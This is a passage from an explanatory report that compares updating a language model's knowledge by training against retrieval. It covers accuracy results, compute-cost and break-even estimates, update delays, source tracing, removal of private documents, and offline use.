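| Han and colleagues, financial documents, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 52.6% | 48.0% | 54.3% |

Combining training with retrieval improves accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains. In the EntiGraph test, training alone gained 16.7 points, retrieval alone gained 20.9, and the two together gained 23.1. This is unsurprising, since both methods supplied the same documents. In two of the tests, the combination did worse than retrieval alone.

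The 2026 results are more favourable to training. Han and colleagues ran the same three tests on Qwen3 8B. Combining training with retrieval beat retrieval alone in all six cases, by 1.4 to 10.3 points and by 5.9 on average. Training alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six.

Some of that improvement probably comes from practice at answering questions. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on generated documents about the stories and practice questions about unrelated medical documents. The model learned the stories more efficiently than from the story documents alone, so the practice had taught it something other than facts. The model in the retrieval-only test had no such practice. Giving it practice questions about unrelated documents would show how much of the 5.9 points comes from knowledge.

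A stronger model may improve accuracy more than either kind of training. In the EntiGraph test, the search placed the right article among its top eight results for 99.6% of questions, so most of the Llama model's remaining errors came from failing to use the retrieved text. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the right article, while Llama scored 62.6% with both training and retrieval.

Temporary updates add even less. Saka trained a model on a set of passages before it answered questions with the same passages in its input. The extra training changed the score by less than half a point.

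These experiments do not test the hardest case for a combined system, in which a fact changes after training. A model trained intensively on Alder Rail's old management might be less likely to use a retrieved announcement of the new management, because models rely less on documents when they are confident in a different answer.

### The cost of computation

Training costs money once per update, while retrieval costs money on every question. A rough calculation shows when one becomes cheaper than the other.

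To predict one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 6 billion tokens, the size of the smaller crawl that Öncel and colleagues used, that is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations

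An Nvidia H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that rate, the update takes about 200 chip-hours, or roughly a day on a machine with eight chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the update would cost about $600.

Suppose retrieval adds 10,000 tokens of web pages to the input for each question. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, so these pages cost $0.10. An assumed search fee of $0.01 brings the total to $0.11 per question, so retrieval would cost as much as the $600 update after about 5,500 questions.

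This comparison is unfair to retrieval, however, because it compares the cost of training a small open model with the price of using a large commercial one. For a model with *N* parameters, reading a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on one takes about 6*N*, so training takes about three times as much compute per token, whatever the model's size. Training on 6 billion tokens therefore takes about as much compute as reading 18 billion with the same model, which is enough for 1.8 million questions at 10,000 tokens each.

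| Retrieval system | Cost per question | Questions before the $600 update is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 with web search | $0.11 | 5,500 |
| The 8-billion-parameter model with web search | $0.0103 | 58,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same documents every time | $0.0025 | 240,000 |
| The 8-billion-parameter model with its own index | $0.0003 | 1.8 million |

The third row uses Anthropic's lower price for text that it has already processed and cached. Caching suits a company whose staff keep asking about the same handbook, but not a news service. The last row leaves out the cost of running the index. For a small model that uses web search, the search fee is nearly all of the cost.

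The two methods also don't improve answers equally, although the calculation assumes they do. After its update, Llama 3.1 8B did 1.9 points better on true-or-false questions about recent events and 3.1 points better on multiple-choice ones. In the BBC test, web search added 31 to 46 points for the five stronger chatbots. These tests used different models and questions, but if an update corrects 2.5 answers in 100 and search corrects 40, the first break-even point rises sixteenfold, from 5,500 questions to about 87,000, and the update may be out of date before the model has answered that many.

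Generated training text costs more per document. If a model with *M* parameters writes *D* tokens and a model with *N* parameters trains on them, the total is about 2*MD* + 6*ND* operations. Han and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to write 700 million tokens and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them, which takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, three quarters of them for the writing. They estimate 18.5 hours on an H100 chip, assuming perfect efficiency and about twice the chip's usual speed for 16-bit numbers. At 40% of the usual speed, it would take about 92 hours and cost $280, or roughly a dollar for each of the 265 documents. Larger models needed less generated text to match retrieval. A 14-billion-parameter model needed about 102 generated tokens for every original one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813.

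### Testing and delay

The $600 covers one successful run. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates per model, and nine full runs would cost $5,400. Developers also have to collect and filter the text, repeat the post-training, and check that the new version still follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. The formula omits this work, which probably costs far more than the chips for a widely used chatbot.

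Updating a trillion-parameter model on the same text would take 125 times as much computation and cost about $75,000. At 11 cents a question, that would cover about 680,000 questions, which a popular chatbot could receive in well under a day. Computing costs are therefore unlikely to be what stops large developers from updating their models every week.

Testing and post-training also take time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two months after the end of its cutoff month, while the small update above would take about a day to train. If a developer released a new version every three months with the same two-month lag, the newest knowledge in use would always be two to five months old. A search engine can find a new page within minutes, and the owner of an index can add one almost as quickly. Neither requires retesting the whole model, but a bad page can affect answers just as fast.

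The calculation also omits the time users wait while a retrieval system searches and reads, and the work of keeping its index current. *Synthesize-on-Graph* argues that training's shorter inputs and lack of a search step outweigh retrieval's slight lead in accuracy. This argument is strongest for documents that many people ask about and that rarely change.

### Tracing, removal and offline use

Singh and colleagues point out that facts stored in weights are hard to trace to a source. If a model generates, without retrieval, the claim that a museum opened in 1931, its developer can search the training text for pages with that year but can't easily tell which of them produced the answer. With retrieval, the software can record exactly which passages the model received. Someone can then test whether a passage affected the answer by removing it and asking again, which is a better check than the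 links in a chatbot's answer.

*Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves facts from UMLS, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them. The system raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B by a relative 6–7% on two sets of medical questions. A doctor can inspect the facts behind an answer, and the operator can correct a fact by editing the database. The system also beat two models trained on the same database, but those were small models of an older design, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more accurate.

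Removing a document from an index is also much easier than removing it from a model's weights. Suppose Alder Rail finds a driver's medical details in its collection of staff documents. If the collection is an index, the company can delete the passage, its vector and any cached copies, and the model can no longer retrieve it. If the company has trained the model on the collection, the reliable solution is to go back to the earlier weights, which LoRA leaves intact, and train again without the document. ReGrad, the system that stores a separate gradient for each passage, would let the company delete only the gradient for that passage.

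Training on other text until the model stops giving the answer isn't a safe substitute. O'Neill and colleagues studied 54 cases in which a model had learned a fact through repetition and later failed every question about it. The original training had made a statement of the fact more probable, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. A model can therefore keep traces of a document that ordinary questions don't reveal, and a different prompt might bring them out. Deleting a passage from an index doesn't change the weights, so traces can also remain if the model saw the text in pretraining.

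Weights have a clear advantage over live search when there is no internet connection, for example on a ship or in a secure building, but a stored index can also work offline. The 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used are about 13 gigabytes of text, less than the 16 gigabytes an 8-billion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per weight. A word-matching index would add several gigabytes. Embeddings would add about 65 gigabytes at 768 32-bit numbers per passage, though compression can reduce this considerably. A laptop could hold all of it. A phone might not have enough memory for both the model and a long input, so a small model trained on a fixed set of documents could be the better choice there.
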